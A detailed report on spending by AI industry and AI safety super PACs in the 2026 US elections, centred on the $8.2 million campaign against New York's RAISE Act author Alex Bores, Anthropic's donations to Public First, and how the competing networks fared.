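The advertisements were about AI at first but soon moved to other subjects. City & State (2026) reported that Think Big, the network's arm for Democratic races, spent nearly $120,000 in December on its first advertisement against Bores. According to Michigan Public, the network warned in an early advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

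In January, Think Big spent $326,000 on an advertisement about Bores's former job at the data company Palantir. The group accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores called the claims "false and defamatory" in a cease-and-desist letter, but Think Big did not back down. Bores says he left Palantir during Trump's first term because of its work on immigration enforcement.

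The network later attacked Bores for his support from Anthropic. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Rival candidates repeated the criticism. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores at a debate that he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bores's campaign mocking the super PAC. The campaign said the super PAC had spent millions accusing the author of the country's strongest AI safety law of secretly working for the AI industry. The post also says that Palantir sponsored the super PAC, but the disclosed donor was Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

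The choice of subjects makes sense for a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* cites a June 2025 poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act. Attacking Bores for writing it might therefore have helped him. Working on technology for ICE was much more likely to put off Democratic voters.

AI groups made similar choices elsewhere. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) describes the Tech Oversight Project's library of more than 175 ads from AI super PACs. Most of the ads don't treat AI as a campaign issue. Leaving AI out does not weaken the threat to politicians, because they could learn from the November announcement why the network was attacking Bores, and the ads only had to give voters a reason to dislike him.

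### How much each side spent

Leading the Future's network attacked first in this race. Think Big had already spent $1.1 million against Bores when Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, put in $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). But Leading the Future told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made a broader case for that view, telling Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws.

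Published totals for the race differ mainly because spending rose fast before the vote. The March figures below come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, and the early June figures come from Transformer's campaign finance tracker. Jenkins takes the last row from Tech Influence Watch, a project by researcher Molly White.

| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
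|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $1.1 million | $0.45 million | Bloomberg Government |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million | Transformer |
| June 4 | $4.17 million | $5.5 million | Transformer |
| Mid-June | $7.6 million | more than $10 million | Newsday |
| After the June 23 primary | about $8 million | nearly $19 million | Jenkins |

About half of the attack money came in the last three weeks. The supporting money came even later. A June 10 filing by Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) shows that it had spent $3.9 million supporting Bores. The PAC's final total was about $13 million, so roughly 70 percent of its spending came in the last two weeks.

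Reports published after the primary also differ because some count only Public First's spending on Bores's side. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which is the $8.2 million against Bores plus about $13.1 million from Public First. The $19 million total combines Public First's spending with nearly $6 million from other groups. These included You Can Push Back, which had already spent $1.9 million by early June, and Guardrails Alliance, a late entrant founded by two Democratic operatives, which spent $285,000.

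Just before the vote, Leading the Future said that Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million through five "dark-money" super PACs. That is more than any independent count of their spending, since Sledge's similar figure of $21.3 million covers both sides. The "dark-money" label is only partly fair, because super PACs must name their donors. By the end of March, for example, Dream NYC had reported raising $402,510, including $290,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, according to Transformer.

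Bores exaggerated in the other direction, saying on election night that his opponents had spent "over $10 million" (WYSU, 2026). The network had promised that much, but federal records show about $8.2 million in spending.

Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. By early June, Transformer's tracker had counted $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $73,800 from people at Google. People at OpenAI gave $57,500, even though the company's president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to the network attacking Bores.

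By the final count, Bores's allies had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. As in the worked example, an ally paid to answer the attack and then kept paying. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor who pledged about $3.5 million, said he got involved because of what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates. Without the attack, some of the money for Bores would probably never have arrived.

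### The polls and the result

Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, won the primary on June 23, 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores had 35, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Schlossberg came a distant third.

Supporters of Bores say the attack made him a contender. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Calvin campaigned for AI safety bills and did not cite a poll. The March polls come from groups with a stake in the race, and their results conflict.

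| Percentage of the vote | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | George Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First's poll, March | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Leading the Future's poll, March | 11 | 6 | 23 | 13 |
| Primary, with 85 percent counted | 35 | 39 | not given | not given |

A poll for Conway, a former Republican and Trump critic, put Bores at 11 percent and Schlossberg at 25, similar to the results of Leading the Future's poll. Both polls are consistent with Calvin's claim that Bores started far behind.

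But both March polls also weaken the case that a backlash explains Bores's gains. Between March and June, he gained 15 points by Public First's poll and 24 by Leading the Future's. Lasher gained more, 20 and 33 points respectively, without attacks that made him a national figure. Many voters were still undecided in March, and support for the other candidates seems to have faded, so Bores would probably have gained some votes even if Leading the Future had stayed out of the race.

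Michigan Public judged just before the vote that the many advertisements, mailers and texts had mostly raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic that the attack had clearly backfired, because the race had narrowed to Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and one of the act's co-sponsors.

### Whether the attack defeated Bores

Lasher had many advantages unrelated to AI. He had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who endorsed him, as did Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC that Bloomberg funded spent $10 million supporting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. That was more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. In March, prediction markets had Lasher well ahead, although neither side's poll showed him with a large lead.

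Lasher beat Bores by about four points, so the attack decided the race if it moved slightly more than two voters in every hundred from Bores to Lasher. Almost anything else could also have decided a race that close, including Bloomberg's money or Nadler's endorsement. Nobody has published evidence that separates these effects.

The effect of the $8.2 million attack on the result is also hard to estimate, because the attack brought Bores much of his publicity and at least part of the $19 million from his allies. He might well have won if the attack had been removed and everything else had stayed the same. But without the publicity and money it brought, he would have been a little-known assembly member running against Lasher, a Kennedy and a television personality. It is quite possible that the advertisements took votes from Bores while the attack as a whole gained him more.

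Leading the Future also got little policy benefit from the result. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Carson had said before the vote that Public First would be comfortable with Lasher and would "win either way."

The network's reaction was muted. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. The network may also have seen little to gain from boasting about the victory of another RAISE Act supporter.

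Leading the Future may have wanted to warn other legislators more than it wanted to defeat Bores. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". He thinks Leading the Future's signal is that legislators who push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect an attack.

In the New York race, the man who wrote the bill faced an $8.2 million campaign, while Lasher, who had co-sponsored it, faced no attack from the network. A legislator could reasonably conclude that leading an AI safety bill is risky but supporting one is not. That could still stop bills, because every bill needs someone to write it, negotiate over it and defend it in public.

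Other legislators could draw the opposite lesson. Bores took 35 percent of the vote against well-connected opponents, became nationally known, and attracted more than two dollars of support for every dollar spent attacking him. On election night he said that the industry's donors had "set out to make people afraid" but had learned how ready people were to push back. That is hard to reconcile with his argument a week earlier that his defeat would frighten politicians everywhere.

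Democratic strategists also thought the publicity hurt the industry. Cooper Teboe, who works with two California congressmen, told The Information that every candidate would now have to explain how they would protect people's jobs from AI. The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future.

However, future sponsors cannot count on the same support. Kovacevich thinks another battle like this one is unlikely. Public First spent $13 million defending the only RAISE Act sponsor in a congressional race, and it could not spend that much on each of dozens of state legislators.

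### Scott Wiener's race in San Francisco

Leading the Future spent nothing against Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, when he ran in 2026 for the House seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. Wiener had done at least as much as Bores to regulate AI developers, which suggests that the group did not mean to punish everyone who wrote an AI safety bill.

Wiener finished first in the June 2 primary, in which the top two candidates advance regardless of party. Ballotpedia's *Scott Wiener (D) and Connie Chan (D) advanced from the top-two primary* lists 11 candidates. Wiener had 41 percent of the vote and Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had 28 percent with many ballots still to count, according to 48 Hills' *Chan and Wiener will face off in November*. Saikat Chakrabarti, a progressive who had spent more than $8 million on his own campaign,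 did not advance.

The AI money in this race helped Wiener. A super PAC called Abundant Future received $500,000 from Public First's nonprofit and more than $100,000 from Larsen, and spent much of its money attacking Chakrabarti, according to Legis1. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, also donated to it. Legis1 describes Wiener's tech money as an asset but also a liability, because opponents used it against him. 48 Hills, a progressive local news site, called him a "corporate Democrat" backed by the tech and property industries.

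Israel divided the candidates more sharply than AI regulation did. The Intercept (2026) describes intense scrutiny of Wiener's record on Israel and his earlier opposition to a ceasefire in Gaza. Chakrabarti wanted a total arms embargo on Israel, while Wiener and Chan favoured conditions on offensive weapons.

Leading the Future has not explained why it attacked Bores but not Wiener. One reason may be that Wiener's rivals were unlikely to be friendlier to the AI industry, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Lasher was no friendlier than Bores. Wiener also had supporters among tech investors, whom the network might not have wanted to offend.

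The network may also have chosen Bores because he looked easier to beat. A group that wants a reputation for ending careers should avoid strong candidates, because a failed attack would make its next threat less believable. It should instead pick someone who will probably lose anyway and let others credit its money for the defeat. In November 2025 Bores was running in a crowded field, and by Calvin's account he was a minor candidate. If the network chose him partly for that reason, his defeat is even weaker evidence of what its money can do.

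### Other bill sponsors

Bores is the only sponsor of a state AI safety bill whom a national AI super PAC is known to have opposed with a major campaign. Several other sponsors ran for office or kept their seats without facing such a campaign.

| Sponsor | Bill | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | RAISE Act, lead sponsor in the New York assembly | Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him; he lost his primary for Congress |
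| Micah Lasher | RAISE Act, co-sponsor | The network did not attack him; he won the same primary |
| Scott Wiener | SB 1047 and SB 53, California | The network did not attack him; he came first in his primary for Congress |
| Doug Fiefia | AI transparency bill, Utah | The White House pressed him to drop the bill; he won his race for the state Senate |

Fiefia, a Republican, came under direct pressure from the Trump administration as part of its campaign against state AI laws. He then made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money an issue in his race. Axios reported his win in the same week as Bores's defeat, and Fiefia said he would keep working on AI policy in the state Senate. His win shows that a sponsor could survive opposition from the leader of his own party, but Axios does not report any super PAC spending against him.

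Andrew Gounardes led the RAISE Act through the New York Senate. No similar campaign against Gounardes appears in reports of the one against Bores. Because he holds state office, spending against him would appear in state records rather than in the federal data that most trackers use.

That gap matters more in states where companies have spent heavily on legislative races. By August 2026, Jenkins reports, more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state races, most of it from Meta and Google. California and Illinois were among the main recipients. Meta's committees were ready to spend $65 million on state races over the election cycle, and Meta and Google had jointly set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for legislative candidates. Jenkins describes this money mainly as support for industry-friendly candidates and names no bill sponsor it targeted. But money for a sponsor's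 opponent attracts less attention than an attack and, as Chamon and Kaplan show with their model, can do the same damage.

Leading the Future itself has mostly supported candidates rather than opposed them. By the summer it had backed 28 and opposed one, according to CNBC. Its other spending in New York supported Democratic members of Congress, including $1.1 million for Ritchie Torres and $289,695 for Yvette Clarke, according to Citation Needed. It also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, in eight states from Arizona to Pennsylvania.

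The network does not attack every candidate who supports state AI rules. It pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, although he had signalled support for a state "AI bill of rights". Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

The network may have attacked only one legislator because the threat worked and other legislators backed down, or because it tried the method once and disliked the result. A single attack is consistent with both explanations, but the network's later conduct gives some support to the second. Wiener was still running, and state legislators such as Fiefia were still openly promoting AI bills. Leading the Future had $34 million unspent in late October, more than four times the cost of its campaign against Bores, and it had not attacked anyone else.

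## The super PACs and company donations in favour of regulation

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded the Public First network in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future, which had launched three months earlier. Public First planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million on the 2026 elections, according to Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*.

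### Public First's structure, aims and spending

Public First consists of an advocacy nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. The third super PAC, also called Public First, mainly raises money for the other two. It took in about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 and passed $3.3 million of that to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios.

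When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to the nonprofit, it listed the policies they both support. They want developers of the most advanced models to be required to show the public how they manage risks. They want the government to control exports of AI chips and regulate the dangers they consider most urgent, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also want Congress to pass a federal framework, but they oppose preempting state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.

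By October 2026 the super PACs had spent $23.3 million on independent expenditures in 14 races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. More than half, $13.2 million, supported Alex Bores. The next largest sums were $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina, and $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican in Texas. In one Florida district, Public First spent $857,000 supporting the Republican Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing another Republican, Daniel Franzese.

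The nonprofit runs its own advertising. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* describes a project that began with more than $7 million in ads featuring four Republican members of Congress who had backed AI safeguards. One of them, Senator Josh Hawley, was not up for election in 2026, so at least some of this money went to rewarding a sitting lawmaker rather than winning votes.

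### Anthropic's two gifts and the condition on them

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Reporters at first treated this as election money. Rozen (2026) wrote in the Reuters story *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* that, according to Anthropic's statement, the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates" who support regulation. Bloomberg's story that day was headlined *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

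In its February statement, Anthropic described a group that would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not say whether the money could go to campaigns.

The condition became public two months later, in April, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Federal law bars government contractors from making political contributions, and Transformer had asked Anthropic whether its gift complied. A spokesperson answered that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". In July, Anthropic (2026) stated a broader condition, that both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local. The April wording would have allowed spending on state legislative races.

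If Anthropic's account is correct, the early reports were wrong about how Public First could use the company's gift. The terms are private, so outsiders cannot check them.

Even with the condition, the gifts can help the network's election work. If Anthropic pays for public education, other donors' money can go to campaigns. An advocacy nonprofit also cannot make campaigning its primary activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. By that rule of thumb, spending $40 million on education would allow the nonprofit to spend nearly $40 million from other donors on campaigns.

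Education can also look much like campaigning. Transformer cites a Public First Action advertisement that told voters "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement does not ask for a vote, so it may not count as political activity under tax rules.

Transformer argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First, even if Anthropic's money never reached a campaign. Politicians who thought Anthropic was paying for campaigns had more reason to believe that Public First could match Leading the Future. Neither Anthropic nor Public First corrected the reports until Transformer asked.

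### Gifts from Anthropic's employees, and its company PAC

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May 2026. Anthropic's condition does not cover this gift, so the super PAC can use it for or against candidates (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026). Five other employees gave $2.15 million in total. Peter Lofgren gave the most, $999,900, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, gave $400,000.

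Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic and lists these employees' gifts under the company's name. This is misleading for the super PACs, since company money may not pay for their campaigns. The six employees' gifts equal about 14 percent of what the super PACs had spent. OpenAI executive Greg Brockman also gave his own money to Leading the Future, so the name "Anthropic's super PAC" is as inaccurate as "OpenAI's super PAC".

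Anthropic registered a company PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Employees fund it, and it gives to candidates from both parties. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) shows that the PAC had raised $403,937 by mid-October and had given candidates $198,250 by December 1. That is about half a percent of what the company gave Public First Action.

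### Chris Larsen and other donors

Several donors say that Leading the Future prompted them to give. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Public First network $500,000 and told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" had motivated him in particular. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he didn't want AI companies to repeat what the crypto industry did in 2024. He has given to candidates in both parties.

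Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, is a much larger donor. He pledged roughly $3.5 million to help Bores, has put tens of millions of dollars into California's legislative races, and has his own super PAC, Grow California, according to KQED's *SF Billionaire Chris Larsen on AI* (2026). Not all of that money should be counted as support for AI regulation, because Larsen also has views on other state issues, including a proposed tax on billionaires, which he opposes.

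Larsen's demands go well beyond Public First's. In October 2026 he called for shutting down all data centres until there are regulations. According to McCormick (2026), in *Chris Larsen*, Larsen called in December for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves and for a halt to training and releasing the most advanced models until federal oversight is in place. Anthropic, in which he is an investor, would also have to stop training new models.

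Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and nonprofit by October, Curi reports. Some Democrats object that the group opposes members of their party, which could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

### How the two networks compare

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money it says it has raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
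| Independent expenditures | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Opposing candidates | $8.2 million, all against Bores | $0.8 million, all against Republicans |
| Cash at the end of June 2026 | $31.5 million in the main super PAC | About $2 million in the three super PACs |

Public First's fundraising total of $80 million comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Like Leading the Future's total, it is self-reported and cannot be confirmed from public filings. Anthropic's July gift would have brought the total above $100 million, unless the $80 million already included that gift as a pledge.

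CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June, out of more than $200 million they said they had raised.

Public First outspent Leading the Future by $5 million in Bores's race. It also spent more on supporting Democrats overall, but only because of Bores. Outside his race, Leading the Future spent $29.4 million and Public First spent $10.1 million.

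Curi reports a wider analysis of spending by supporters of regulation, which found that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million, more than Leading the Future's $37.6 million. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the $48 million includes individuals' donations. Leading the Future's total also excludes the money that Meta and Google put into state races.

Eth predicted that a smaller network could compete with a larger one, because voters already wanted more regulation and because the first advertisements in a race, which make a candidate known, do more than later ones. Carson similarly told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85 percent of public opinion than $100 million and 15 percent. But in its largest race, Public First did most of its spending for Bores in the last two weeks of the campaign.

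Leading the Future received about 99 percent of its disclosed money from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, so it can lose a lot of funding if one donor changes their mind. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to Curi. The withdrawal supports the explanation that the network's claimed totals included money it had not received.

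Outsiders cannot tell how concentrated Public First's funding is, because its nonprofit passes money to its super PACs without naming the original donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* traced at least $5.5 million that moved this way in the network's first months. Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million more from the nonprofit in the second quarter of 2026. Together, these transfers equal about two-thirds of the network's independent expenditures. If Anthropic's condition held, none of this money came from Anthropic.

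The network that campaigns for transparency from AI companies discloses less about its own donors than its opponent, whose super PACs name the people and companies that fund them. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors with Transformer. The arrangement is legal, and Cohen called it "pretty standard".

Leading the Future's disclosure also has gaps. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not name its donors, and its super PACs route payments through new Delaware companies. Perplexity, a government contractor subject to the ban on contractors' political gifts, gave its $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer. Anthropic faced the same ban and restricted how its gift could be used.

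Both networks have a separate arm for each party and back allies who already hold office. But Leading the Future kept a large reserve in its super PAC, which made it easier to threaten candidates in later races, while Public First's super PACs spent most of what they received. Public First's nonprofit had more than $50 million in April, according to Carson, but some of that was restricted money from Anthropic. Carson promised politicians that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", but keeping that promise depends on donors continuing to give.

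### What each network wants from Congress

Leading the Future also says it wants federal rules. Its leaders told Axios they would judge candidates by their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI" that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. According to Transformer, Public First usually accuses Leading the Future of claiming to want a federal standard while privately fighting regulation outright. Public First has an interest in making this accusation, but the two groups' stated programmes do differ in three ways.

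The most important difference between Leading the Future and Public First is over state AI laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework to replace them. Public First accepts that a federal law may override them, but only if its safeguards are stronger, and wants state laws to stay in force until then.

Public First is also more specific about what the federal law should contain. It calls for rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and for disclosure by developers of the most advanced models. Leading the Future's statement lists goals, such as safety and jobs, but no duties for developers.

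The third difference is over chips. Public First supports export controls to keep the United States ahead of China. Leading the Future also campaigns on beating China, but it argues that strict regulation at home would slow American companies down.

If Congress considered a bill that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with voluntary testing, Public First would have to oppose it under its own terms, while Leading the Future could support it. If the bill instead required independent audits and gave a regulator power to block dangerous models, Public First could accept the loss of the state laws. Leading the Future's response to the second bill would show whether it wants federal regulation or mainly wants to end state regulation.

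### Whether the rules would favour Anthropic

Critics of Anthropic say it supports regulation because regulation helps its business. A large company can afford to comply with safety rules more easily than a small rival can. Supporting the rules may also earn the company goodwill from lawmakers, customers and employees. 404 Media reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states. Campaign Legal Center objects to the money on both sides, and treats Anthropic's gifts and Leading the Future's as parts of one industry effort that drowns out the public.

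Anthropic responded to the business argument in its February statement, writing that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models.

The thresholds in the state bills largely support this reply. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which includes Anthropic and excludes almost every start-up. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would normally fall well below these limits.

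But a rule that binds Anthropic can still cost it less than it costs other developers. Anthropic first published its own safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 mostly required it to continue what it was already doing. A developer with $600 million in revenue has the same main duties as Anthropic and far less money to meet them. OpenAI, Google and Meta are large enough that the cost hardly matters, so SB 53 gives Anthropic little advantage over its main American rivals.

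The reply is weakest on chip exports. Export controls restrict Nvidia's sales and make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with Anthropic, but they place no comparable limit on Anthropic. In July the company also asked for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Both policies may be justified on security grounds, but they would also protect Anthropic's business.

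Other proposals in the July statement would burden Anthropic more than SB 53 does. The company wants mandatory testing and independent evaluation of models that pose catastrophic risks, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block a model's release. These proposals are stricter than those it supported in 2024, when it asked California to weaken SB 1047's pre-harm enforcement.

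## What the election spending achieved

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). The candidates they backed won reliably in safe seats but did badly in close ones. Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories.

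A super PAC can get what it wants even when the candidates it backs lose, if lawmakers become friendlier to it or stop writing bills it dislikes. Those effects are much harder to measure than votes.

### Where the $79 million went

Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of the total. Public First's two party arms had spent $26.4 million by December 1, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Most of the remaining $15 million or so came from smaller groups, such as Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds.

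Most of the money went to primaries. Sledge found that by late October the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on them, including the $21.3 million spent for and against Alex Bores. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending, or about $3 million, had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny. Its general election spending finished at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to Wired's reporting as summarised by Stan.

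Sledge attributes this caution to public opinion. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A network that courts both parties also has reason to avoid contested general elections, because helping one party's candidate means opposing the other party in the contest for control of Congress. The crypto industry took that risk in Ohio, where it tried to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown won, and Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report that crypto lobbyists trying to make peace with Democrats are now "running into a wall of resentment".

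It is hard to tell from White's totals which party the AI industry preferred. They put the spending that benefited Democrats at $50.2 million and the spending that benefited Republicans at $28.8 million, but more than half of the Democratic share was the roughly $27 million that all sides spent on Bores. White's chart shows only $838,000 in attacks that helped Republicans, so it must count Leading the Future's $8.2 million campaign against Bores as help for the other Democrats in his primary.

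### The competitive races in November

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, supporting the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

The table lists close November races in which AI groups spent money on the general election or the earlier primary. It covers races with a result by November 4 and draws on White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), except for the South Carolina total, which comes from Citation Needed. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

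| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
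| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
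| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |

Leading the Future's candidates lost both their races in the table. Supporters of regulation did somewhat better. They beat Evans in Colorado and Buckhout in North Carolina, but Public First's candidate in Alabama lost.

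Nearly every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, and 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, reads the results as a rejection of President Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country voted just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. With an error of that size, many Republicans who seemed slightly ahead would lose, regardless of who had paid for their advertisements.

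Graham's defeat is weak evidence that AI industry spending was ineffective, and even weaker evidence that it hurt her, since she could have lost by more without it. Her opponent's nickname for her suggests that the association with data centres was a liability, but nobody has measured how many votes she lost because of it.

The morning after the election, White counted $4.1 million in spending on Graham. Stan's article gives $4.8 million, and the latest tally is $5.2 million. Late filings probably explain most of the difference. Even the lowest figure was far more than AI groups spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election.

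Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan. Citation Needed lists its remaining cash as zero, which is hard to reconcile with the filings. The network's super PACs had disclosed about $75.9 million in gifts and spent $37.6 million on candidates. If Stan's figure is right, roughly $18 million went to running costs, state committees, the network's nonprofit and other spending that does not count as independent expenditures.

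### Why a win rate misleads

A group can win most of its races without changing any results if it mostly supports candidates who would have won anyway. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and tests for it by separating safe races from competitive ones. She counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, which forecasts elections, rates it a toss-up or leaning towards one party, and a primary if the polls are close.

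Counting crypto and AI groups together, she found that 61 percent of the contests they entered were safe bets, which received 18 percent of the money. Competitive contests made up 26 percent of the contests and received 72 percent. Sledge's 5 percent figure is much lower because it leaves out crypto groups and primaries.

Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, a spokesman said after the election. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) breaks down that record.

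| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100 percent |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56 percent |
| Both groups added together | 84 | 92 | 91 percent |

White's figures add up to slightly fewer races than Fairshake claimed, but the win rate is almost the same. If Fairshake's money had no effect and each of the 18 competitive races was a coin toss, Fairshake would be expected to win nine of them, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90 percent. Its actual rate was 91 percent. Even if it had lost every competitive race, it could still have advertised a success rate of 80 percent.

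Fairshake's results look very different when measured by dollars instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side, largely because of one race in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million supporting Brown's opponent and attacking Brown. A count of races gives that defeat the same weight as a $150,000 gift to an incumbent in a safe seat.

The AI networks' win records are also weak evidence that their spending changed results. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI groups usually support incumbents, who win most elections anyway. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Two had not yet faced their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost. Public First had won every race except Bores's.

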